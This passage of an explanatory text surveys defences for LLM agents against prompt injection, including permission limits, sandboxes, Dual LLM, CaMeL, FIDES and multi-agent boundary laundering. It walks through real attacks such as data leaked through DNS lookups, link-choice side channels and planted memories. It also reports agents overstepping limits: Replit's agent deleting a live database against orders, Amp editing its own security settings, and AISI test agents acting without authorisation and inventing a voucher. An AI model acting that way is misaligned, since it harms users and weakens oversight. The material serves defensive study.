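A stranger can't open the user's salary file or send mail from the user's account, so the assistant can't do either after reading the stranger's message. It can still show the user a summary. After reading a message from a colleague who has access to a shared project folder, it could open that folder. The rule also prevents the agent that tidies files from deleting any after it reads the stranger's document, since the stranger has no permission to delete them.

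Because the software sends the full history to the model each time, the permissions have to stay low until the user starts a session without the stranger's text. The software also has to know who wrote each passage. If a colleague forwards a customer's email, the permissions should drop to the customer's level.

Permissions should also account for data already in the prompt. Suppose the assistant opens the salary file and then reads a stranger's email. An operator might carelessly let the assistant keep its permission to send email, since strangers can send mail from their own accounts. But the stranger has no right to send the user's data, which is now in the assistant's prompt. The operator should therefore define permissions narrowly, as in "send this user's data to this address".

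The rule prevents an attacker from gaining anything by writing to the agent, but it makes a general-purpose assistant much less useful, because an ordinary inbox contains text from people who share almost no permissions. Splitting the agent into one part that reads and another that acts can make some of the lost tasks possible again.

### The email assistant with one permission removed

The email assistant has all three properties on Willison's list and all three on Meta's. Each of the following changes prevents some attacks but also limits what the assistant can do.

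| Change | Attack that ends | Attack that remains | Task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads mail only from approved senders | An injection in a stranger's message | An injection that an approved sender forwards, or one from an approved sender's stolen account | Summarising mail from new customers |
| It can't open private files | Theft of the salary file | Theft of the inbox's contents, and fraudulent mail in the user's name | Finding and sending a document that someone has asked for |
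| It can't send mail | Theft by email, and fraudulent mail in the user's name | A misleading summary, or theft by another route | Sending the flight number to the user's partner |
| It can send mail only to the user's contacts | Sending a file directly to a stranger | Sending a file to the wrong contact, or a hostile message to all of them | Replying to someone new |

Removing access to the files still leaves the agent with private data in the inbox. Willison gives the example of a message with instructions for an assistant to forward its user's password reset emails and then delete them. An attacker could use those emails to take over the user's other accounts.

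Removing permission to send is more effective, and the user can still ask for drafts and send them personally. But the operator also has to block other ways for data to leave. If the program that displays the summary automatically loads images from any web address, an injection can use an image to send data out even though the assistant has no tool for sending mail.

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack that stole data through Microsoft Copilot without any action by the user, fits the same pattern. It needed untrusted mail, access to private data and an automatic way to send data out, and removing any one of them would have stopped the theft. Blocking the automatic sending would usually affect the user least, since a Copilot that ignored mail from outsiders couldn't answer questions about it, and one without access to company data would have little purpose. Under the permission-drop rule, Copilot would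 have lost access to the company's data as soon as it read the outsider's email.

Requiring a user to act before data can leave may not prevent theft. In a separate Copilot vulnerability described by Christodorescu and colleagues, Copilot invisibly encoded private data in an ordinary-looking link, and the data went to the attacker when the user clicked it.

### Eleven attacks and the limits that might have stopped them

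Christodorescu and colleagues analyse that vulnerability and ten other attacks on real agents. The table gives the limits they suggest.

| Target | What the deceived agent did | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link | Block hidden data in links, and ask the user before accessing sensitive data |
| Devin, a coding agent | Put its whole file system on a public web server | Let it open only preset network ports |
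| Devin, in another attack | Sent out passwords and other secrets | Block connections to arbitrary servers, and deny access to secret files by default |
| ChatGPT's Mac app | Stored a planted memory that made it send out every conversation | Check memories before storing them, and don't load images from untrusted sources |
| Amp, a coding agent | Changed its own settings so that it could run malicious commands | Stop it from editing its security settings |
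| DeepSeek's chatbot | Produced a script that stole the user's login token | Keep uploaded text apart from executable web code |
| Command-line tools | Printed control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Remove dangerous codes from the output |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Copied personal data from one site to the attacker's | Isolate the sites, or track where data may go |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leaked secrets after reading a planted support ticket | Restrict it to the current project's files |
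| Claude Code, a coding agent | Sent out secret keys with a network-testing command | Let the command contact only approved addresses |
| Agents that operate a computer | Pasted a web page's malicious command into a terminal | Separate web content from system tools |

By their analysis, all eleven attacks moved data or instructions where they shouldn't have gone, and six also exploited permissions broader than the task required. This supports least privilege but also shows its limits. Operator, for example, needed to visit websites where the user was logged in, and the attack moved data between those sites. The cases are a selection, so six out of eleven isn't an estimate of how often excessive permissions cause attacks in general.

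### Sandboxes, networks and credentials

A coding agent needs to run programs, and it's hard to list every harmful program in advance. Operators can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files and tools the job needs. The agent can act freely inside it, but the operating system or a separate virtual machine stops the agent from reaching anything else. The attack on Amp shows why the agent must not be able to change the sandbox's settings.

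A sandbox also protects against attacks that contain no hostile instruction for a filter to find. In August 2026, Willison described how the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code in auto mode. Rehberger got the agent to unpack an archive containing a file with the same name as one of Python's standard components. When the agent later ran an otherwise harmless command, Python loaded the attacker's file instead of the standard one. Rehberger claimed that the attack worked 80% of the time.

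Earlier that month, Anthropic had reported that Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against its newer models in auto mode, and that none succeeded. Those attempts apparently did not include Rehberger's method. In a few of his runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's command. An operator therefore needs a way to shut down the whole sandbox from outside. Willison agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox was the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker, and that it should contain no home directories or cloud credentials.

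Most sandboxes need some network access, so the operator also has to limit where the agent can connect, which is harder than it looks. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but made an exception for `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable. Before `ping` can contact a machine, the network has to look up the machine's name. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an injected agent put secret keys in the name, so the lookup delivered them to the attacker's server.

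An agent that can open only a fixed list of addresses can still leak information through which ones it opens. Anthropic's chatbot Claude could open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it or a page it had already opened linked to it. This prevented an injection from getting Claude to send out private data by adding it to an address. But Ayush Paul built a website whose pages had a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. According to Willison, this revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened.

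The check limited the agent to permitted addresses, but an attacker could see which one it chose. A choice among *n* addresses can reveal up to log₂ *n* bits, or about 4.7 bits when there is one address for each of 26 letters, so five clicks can reveal a five-letter name. The check worked as intended each time, but its rule allowed the theft. A deterministic check removes uncertainty about the model's behaviour, but its designers may still have missed a way to steal data.

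Credentials, the passwords and tokens that give an agent access to other systems, need limits too. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the prompt and giving agents short-lived ones that work only for a particular task and system. If an attacker steals a token that lets the email assistant read five messages in the next ten minutes, the attacker can still use it during that time but not afterwards, so a short life mainly prevents one successful attack from becoming permanent access. Operators have to be able to both stop an agent and cancel its tokens, because stopping the agent may leave its tokens valid, and cancelling them doesn't stop work already in progress.

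### Human approval

When an agent needs a dangerous combination of permissions, the usual remedy is to have it ask the user before acting. This protects the user only if they read the request. In a test with 1,053 paid developers using a coding agent, Anthropic replaced one approval request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions.

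The result comes from the company that sells auto mode, and people may be less careful in a paid test than with their own files. Willison finds the result plausible because users who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention, but he points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through. Human approval is therefore also a probabilistic defence, and in this test it missed far more dangerous actions than the classifier did.

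Approval may work better when requests are rare and specific. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the data involved and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar service. For the email assistant, the software could show "Send salaries.xlsx to an address you have never written to" and require no approval for reading mail or writing a draft. Ordinary software should take the file name and address from the tool call, because a deceived model might describe the action as routine.

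Users also switch approvals off when there are too many. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had disabled approvals for the ticketing system or let the agent run without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues advise against asking for confirmation every time a browsing agent opens a page, since users may lack the patience or knowledge to judge. An operator can reduce the number of questions with fixed rules that forbid actions the agent never needs and allow those that can't do serious harm.

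### Limits that also contain accidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no changes. No attacker was involved, so even a perfect injection filter would not have prevented the deletion.

Lemkin's order was only text in a prompt, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. If the agent had worked on a copy, the same mistake would have destroyed only the copy. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. A credential without the right to delete would also have prevented the loss, and an approval request might have prevented it if Lemkin had read it.

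The trifecta would not have flagged this agent, since nobody stole anything, and the Rule of Two would have allowed it to work alone if it read only trusted text. But anyone who listed the worst series of tool calls the agent could make would have put deleting the live database near the top, without having to predict whether an attacker or a mistake would cause it.

Permissions can be too broad for a task even when each one seems reasonable. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that the agent's work can continue. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. A rule that sends all new commitments to an employee would stop the agent from renewing the subscription itself, and would also stop it from obeying a fake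 invoice that told it to sign up for something.

Limits on network access can also contain agents that nobody has deceived. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents unrestricted internet access during a test of their hacking skills. According to Willison, the institute found 19 instances in 122 attempts where agents took unauthorized action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for it. These actions could not have reached anyone if the agents had been on an isolated network.

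A limit strong enough for accidents may be too weak for attacks. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, a backup on the same server will probably survive. An attacker who controls the agent can delete the backup first, so the operator needs to keep the backup where none of the agent's credentials work.

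## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Removing an assistant's permissions whenever it reads a stranger's message prevents the stranger from exploiting them, but also makes the assistant much less useful. Privilege separation can recover some of that usefulness by splitting the system so that the part exposed to untrusted content lacks the permissions of the part that acts.

### Splitting OpenSSH in two

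OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server has to accept data from anyone who connects, even before they give a password. It also needs superuser rights, which give control over the whole machine, to check passwords, prove the machine's identity and open sessions. A programming error in the server could therefore give a stranger control of the machine.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman divide the server into two processes. One, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights but leaves all network traffic to the other, which is unprivileged. The unprivileged process runs under an otherwise unused account, with an empty directory in place of the file system. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request from a short list. The monitor checks whether the request is valid at that stage of the login, and shuts down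 if it isn't.

The monitor's replies reveal as little as possible. For example, the server has to sign some data with a secret key to prove the machine's identity. The unprivileged process can get a signature from the monitor but never the key. It can also submit a password and learn whether it is correct, but it can't read the password database. After a successful login, the process that serves the user has only that user's rights.

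Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker who exploits an error in the unprivileged process controls it completely, much as the calculation of *C*(*P*) assumes that the attacker controls the model's output. The split moved about two-thirds of the code, including outside libraries, into the unprivileged part. It required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000, and logins were not noticeably slower. The new design would have limited the damage from several serious earlier errors, including one in an outside compression library. It also limited the damage from errors that nobody knew about when it was built. An attacker can still try to exhaust the machine's resources or exploit a mistake in the monitor, which is why the monitor accepts only a short list of requests and checks them strictly.

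The monitor can check a password without trusting the unprivileged process. An email assistant is harder to split, because the right action often depends on what a message means, and the software needs a language model to work that out.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, connects the two.

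Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it in the variable `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it displays the reply to the user. The privileged model has handled only the two variable names, so an instruction in the email can't influence its tool calls.

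The privileged model may see the quarantined model's output only if ordinary software can verify that the output is harmless. For instance, if the quarantined model sorts a message into one of five categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of the five and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also still trick the user, by sending an email that makes the quarantined model write a summary containing encoded private data and telling the user to paste the data into the attacker's website to get a funny picture.

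*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, pointed out another gap, which Willison hadn't noticed. He acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the DeepMind paper's example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model makes a sound plan to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The controller then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker. Similarly, a hostile invoice could change the amount of a payment that the user requested.

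### A plan in the form of a program

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". It keeps Willison's two models, but the privileged one writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. To get information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a specified format, such as an email address.

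An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It tags every value with where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data, unlike Hardy's tickets. If the program computes one value from another, the interpreter carries the tags over to the new value. Before each tool call, it checks the tags on the call's arguments against a security policy. For example, the policy might always allow reading mail but allow sending it only to a trusted recipient. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can refuse it or ask the user.

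CaMeL therefore protects the plan and the data by different means. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Hostile text can still affect which branch of the program runs. If the user says to reply only when Bob asks a question, a stranger may be able to trigger the reply, but can't add a step that deletes files. The policy guards against the remaining danger, that a legitimate step runs with a false address or the wrong file.

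The design also has a privacy advantage. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model on the user's own machine could do the reading. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the user's requests but not the mail.

### Sending Bob the file he asked for

In the email assistant, a user might say, "Send Bob the file he asked for." The privileged model could write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

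```
mail    = find_mail(sender_name="Bob", newest=5)
name    = ask_reader("Which file does Bob want?", mail, FileName)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", mail, EmailAddress)
file    = open_file(name)
send_mail(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Bob wants the budget, but a stranger posing as Bob has also written to the user. The stranger claims that Bob has a new address and needs the salary file, and tells the assistant to forward the last ten emails there too.

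| Step | Result without the stranger's message | Result with it | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the mail | Bob's message | Bob's message and the stranger's | It comes from outside senders |
| Extract the file name | The budget | The salary file | It comes from the mail, so it is untrusted |
| Extract the address | Bob's address | The stranger's address | It comes from the mail, so it is untrusted |
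| Open the file | The budget's contents | The salaries | Who may read the file |
| Send it | The policy allows this, since Bob is a contact who may read the budget | The policy forbids this, since the stranger is neither a contact nor a permitted reader | No new value |

The order to forward ten emails has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the privileged model never reads the order. The false file name and address are accepted because both are in the right format. Under the Dual LLM pattern alone, the stranger would then receive the salaries, but CaMeL's policy check blocks that last step.

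A rule allowing mail only to the user's contacts would have stopped this theft too, without a second model or a special interpreter. But CaMeL also blocks some attacks that the contacts rule permits. If the stranger asks the assistant to send a hostile message to everyone in the address book, the assistant can't, because the program created from the user's request doesn't email everyone.

The result also depends on what the policy checks. Suppose the stranger gives Bob's real address and changes only the file name. If the policy checks only that the recipient is a contact, the software sends Bob the file of everyone's salaries. If it also checks who may read the file, the software blocks the email. But this stricter policy would also block a legitimate email sending Bob the budget if nobody had yet listed him as one of its readers.

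The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, claims that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, report that it was much more secure on that benchmark than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or a filter on the agent's tools, though it completed somewhat fewer tasks. Willison thought CaMeL was the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. The CaMeL paper also says that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because people have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies.

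### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by origin and secrecy and checks the labels before using or sending it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues apply the idea more formally in FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

In its simplest form, each value in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, public or secret. A result gets the most restrictive label of its inputs:

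ℓ(result) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive one that respects both. For example, if the assistant combines a secret, trusted salary file with a public, untrusted web page, the result is secret and untrusted.

Labels can also list people. If Anna, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Integrity labels list who could have influenced a text, so these lists grow when documents are combined. If Anna, Bob and Carol could have written one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan the other, any of the four could have influenced the result.

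FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call:

- The assistant may take a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if the decision to take it and the data it uses are both trusted.
- The assistant may send data only to people who are all permitted to read it.

The secrecy policy alone would not stop an injection from causing a harmful action, but it would limit what the action could reveal. The integrity policy alone would let secrets leave, but only when trusted information led to the decision to send them. An operator can relax the integrity policy for some arguments, for instance by requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing its text to include web search results.

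Labelling a language model's output is difficult because any part of the prompt might have influenced any part of the output. The safe assumption is that every output has the combined label of the entire prompt. One email from a stranger would then make every later tool call untrusted, limiting the agent as much as lowering its permissions for the whole session would.

FIDES avoids this by keeping such content out of the prompt. When a tool returns a value whose label is more restrictive than the prompt's current label, the software stores the value and shows the model only a variable name. Unlike the Dual LLM pattern, FIDES leaves other values visible. If the operator trusts the date of an email but not its subject or text, the model can still read the date.

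Sometimes the main model has to know what a message says to choose the next step. Suppose the user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The main model can ask a quarantined model whether any of them does, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. A hostile email can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details in a fixed format, and the main model passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A stranger might still create a false appointment. The operator therefore has to decide whether a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted mail may lead to a calendar entry, and can decide differently for a payment.

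### What the formal guarantee says

The guarantee about secrets is called explicit secrecy. Let *d* be all the data that the tools can reach, and write *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ if two versions of the data look identical to an outsider who can see only the public parts. Suppose the agent starts with *d*₁ and takes a series of steps whose combined effect on the data is the function *g*. Explicit secrecy holds if

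*g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂) for every *d*₂ such that *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂.

This means the outsider would have seen the same result if the secret data had been different and the agent had taken the same steps. For example, if the assistant sends Bob the budget, changing someone's salary in another file must not change what Bob receives.

The condition that the agent takes the same steps matters because the choice of steps can also reveal information. Suppose a confidential file determines whether the assistant downloads a supplier's price list. The download request contains nothing from the file, but the supplier sees it and may guess that the company plans to buy. Explicit secrecy doesn't rule out such leaks, or leaks through the timing of messages. A stronger guarantee, called non-interference, would rule out the first kind. But Costa and colleagues argue that it would be too restrictive, since after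 reading anything secret, the agent could hardly use any tool with effects an outsider can see.

The guarantee also permits some false output. If a user asks the assistant to send a summary to a colleague, a hostile email can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and the colleague gets an empty message. An operator can prevent this by requiring the message text to be trusted as well, but then the assistant can't send summaries of strangers' mail.

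### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the prompt. The attack used a version of AgentDojo's fixed message that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The table gives the number of injections that achieved the attacker's goal, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. It also gives the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

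| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel tasks completed | Banking tasks completed | Slack tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES, without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

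The policies alone explain why no injections succeeded, since the basic agent also allowed none once it had them. The variables and quarantined model in FIDES let the agent complete more tasks under those policies. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with policies completed 50% of tasks and the basic agent with policies completed 42%, which is the 8-point advantage that Costa and colleagues emphasise. An operator deciding whether to install FIDES would also want to compare it with the undefended agent, which completed 84%.

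Perhaps a secure agent shouldn't do some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payments because the instructions come from an untrusted source. Other tasks failed because the model made mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average advantage over the basic agent with policies doubled to 16 points. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose fewer tasks to such mistakes.

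The benchmark's attacks were fixed. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a filter, but it matters less here because rewriting a message doesn't change its label. How the data was labeled is a bigger concern. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. An operator doesn't know this and has to work out from each tool's design which data a stranger could have written.

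### Six patterns

Many operators don't need a general-purpose assistant and can use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What it isolates | What it forbids | Suitable task |
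|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model from the results of its actions | Returning any tool output to the model | A customer service chatbot that links to an order or a settings page |
| Plan-then-execute | The choice of tool calls from what the tools return | Any call that isn't in the original plan | Sending today's schedule to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | Each document from the others | Tool calls by the models that read the documents, and unchecked text from them to a model with tools | Finding this month's invoices in a folder |
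| Dual LLM | The model with tools from untrusted text | Tool calls by the model that reads, and unchecked text from it to the model that acts | A booking assistant |
| Code-then-execute | The program from the data it processes | Any step that isn't in the program | An assistant for mail and calendars |
| Context minimisation | The final reply from the user's original wording | Keeping the user's prompt after it has become a database query | A chatbot that quotes car prices |

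Hostile text can still do some damage under most of these patterns. With plan-then-execute, a hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient to the email to the user's boss, but it can rewrite the whole message. Code-then-execute has the same weakness unless the operator adds policies, as in CaMeL.

Map-reduce can be stricter because its output is limited. Suppose an assistant has to send a month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, then another model writes the email using the files marked yes. An attacker can get a malicious file included by deceiving the model that reads it, but could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice.

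Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. Someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. If the software turns the request into a database query and then deletes the original wording, the instruction is no longer in the prompt when the model writes the quote.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, Dual LLM and code-then-execute suitable for an email and calendar assistant. They doubt that an agent built on current kinds of language model can do arbitrary tasks and still offer reliable guarantees. CaMeL and FIDES partly support this view, since neither can handle tasks in which a stranger's text has to determine what the agent does next.

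### Agents that give orders to other agents

Developers increasingly have one agent divide a job among several others. CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail in such a group even when every agent runs CaMeL.

They built a system of three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent received the user's requests, a second could query a database, and a third could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the system to summarize all the job applicants and send the summary to a colleague named Julie on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

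The database agent returned the records, and the coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise them. At that point, neither agent's privileged model had seen the hidden instruction. But the coordinating agent put the summary into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the attacker's instruction as a trusted order and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

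The experiment used agents with no security policies, so it tested only the protection of the plan. A rule that mail may go only to the user's contacts would presumably have stopped the email. A policy based on the address's origin might not have stopped it, because the messaging agent's records would have shown that the address came from its user.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. One carries the instruction, and the other carries any values from untrusted data, with their labels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction but sees only the values' names. To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran five models.

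| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL already stopped nearly all of these attacks, so the last step improved the result only slightly. It still matters because anyone who knows about the gap can write an attack that uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue mathematically that the gap is general. Under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, control-flow integrity in each agent does not ensure it for the whole group if there are at least two agents and one tool returns untrusted data. Agents complete fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL, though the reduction tends to be smaller with more capable models and is modest for the strongest.

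### Other recent results

Some simpler designs also hold up when the attacker adapts. Ma and colleagues found five defences that kept the fixed attack's success near zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini. Inexpensive revised injections got past all of them except Progent, whose rules for tool calls don't depend on recognising hostile text. They conclude that some defences remain useful against an adaptive attacker, especially those that constrain the agent's actions. Such defences need a clear specification of what the user wants, so they are harder to apply when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says.

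*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) follows the design of OpenSSH by running the language model in one process and the software that carries out its actions in another. A separate validator examines every proposed action. To test this boundary, Fokou left out the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the validator, as if an attacker already had complete control of the agent. This is a good test of privilege separation because the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injection. With default settings, the validator blocked 98.9% of the calls, so about three got through. It blocked all 280 at its strictest setting.

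The 98.9% is a catch rate on a list of attacks that Fokou wrote, so it has the same limits as a filter's catch rate. Some of the validator's checks are fixed rules, but others use a classifier or a language model, which an attacker might also deceive. Putting the checks in a separate process prevents the agent from switching them off, but doesn't make them deterministic.

### What the guarantees assume

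If CaMeL or FIDES works as intended, the chance of success *q* is zero for every attack that its policies forbid, as it is for SQL injection with parameterised queries. But this depends on several assumptions, and an attacker can look for a case where one is false.

This separation assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. The privileged model follows whatever the user types, so a user who copies a paragraph from a hostile web page into the request gives the attacker direct access to the plan. FIDES also treats the operator's instructions and the descriptions of the tools as trusted. An operator who installs a tool from an unknown developer therefore has to check its description as well as its code.

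The labels also have to be correct, and it's easy to get one wrong. In the banking tests of FIDES, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues had labelled transaction amounts as trusted and subject lines as untrusted. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without looking at the subject line, which the policy allowed. But anyone who sends money chooses the amount, so in a real bank a stranger might be able to trigger the password change with an unusually large payment.

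Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier has approved it. This would let the agent complete more tasks, but an attacker who got a document past the classifier would also get past the policy. Consequential actions would again depend on a filter, and Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

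Correct labels help little if the policy is wrong. In the case where Bob receives everyone's salaries, the interpreter correctly enforces a careless policy.

The interpreter, or whatever software tracks the labels, must be free of bugs that compromise security. If it loses a label when the program joins two pieces of text, an untrusted address can pass as a trusted one. The equivalent part of OpenSSH was the monitor, which had only about 900 lines, few enough for people to examine closely. Each feature added to an agent's interpreter is another place where it could lose a label, and multi-CaMeL exists because labels got lost between agents.

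Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES depend on tools whose names and arguments have a clear meaning. For example, a policy can restrict a tool that sends mail because the recipient is one of its arguments. But many browsing agents work by clicking at screen positions and pressing keys, and a rule about which positions are safe to click would make no sense. A system called ceLLMate instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Clicking "Send" and pressing Enter may produce the same request, so one rule can cover both. Somebody still has to know what each request does on each website, and ceLLMate gets some of this information from the websites' developers.

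## What restriction and separation cost, and what they leave open

Restriction and separation protect an email assistant by preventing a stranger's text from triggering a consequential action. But users often want someone else's text to trigger one. Suppose a user has told the assistant to pay approved refunds, and an employee emails to ask for a refund of an $80 train fare, saying that the department head has approved it. The right action depends on whether the department head did approve it.

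*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses a similar email to make the main objection to separation. The email contains no hidden order, and the only possible problem is that its claim might be false. A design that prevents the email from having any effect on the payment prevents fraud, but also makes the agent ignore genuine approvals.

Separation doesn't have to block every true claim, although the strictest designs come closer to doing so. Under CaMeL, the quarantined model could check whether an email mentions an approval, and the policy would determine whether the result may lead to a payment. If it may, someone who lies about an approval gets the money, and if it may not, an honest employee has to wait for the user. Somebody has to choose between these two errors for each kind of action.

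### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse the problem using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. The theory holds that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an agent's actions as well as its disclosures.

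| Parameter | What it specifies for an agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The employee, or someone using the employee's name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The owner of the bank account that gets the money |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The company, which is paying |
| Information type | What action or data the request involves | An $80 payment for a train fare |
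| Transmission principle | What authority permits the action | The user's instruction to pay approved refunds |

Many attacks supply a false value for one parameter. An email that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. Even an agent that identifies all five parameters correctly still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can target that judgement too. For example, an email might urge the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If the claim is true, confirming probably serves the user.

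The theory helps an operator list what the assistant would need to know before acting, but it doesn't supply the norm, which may be unclear or disputed. Users often delegate in vague terms, and two managers in the same company may disagree about which refunds need approval.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Their argument has three premises:

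1. For an action that depends on context, some claim would make the action appropriate if it were true.
2. An attacker can make that claim when it is false.
3. The agent can't distinguish the false claim from a true one with the evidence it has.

The first premise is true of refunds but not of every action. If no email could justify sending the whole payroll to an anonymous address, the operator can forbid that transfer without blocking anything legitimate. The second premise is true of anything a stranger can write in the body of an email, but not of a record that only the finance department can change. The third premise is the most open to challenge because it depends on what the agent can check.

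Formally, the argument involves two situations that look identical to the agent. The action is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other, where an attacker has created the resemblance. The agent therefore acts with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same decision on the same evidence will always err in one of the two situations.

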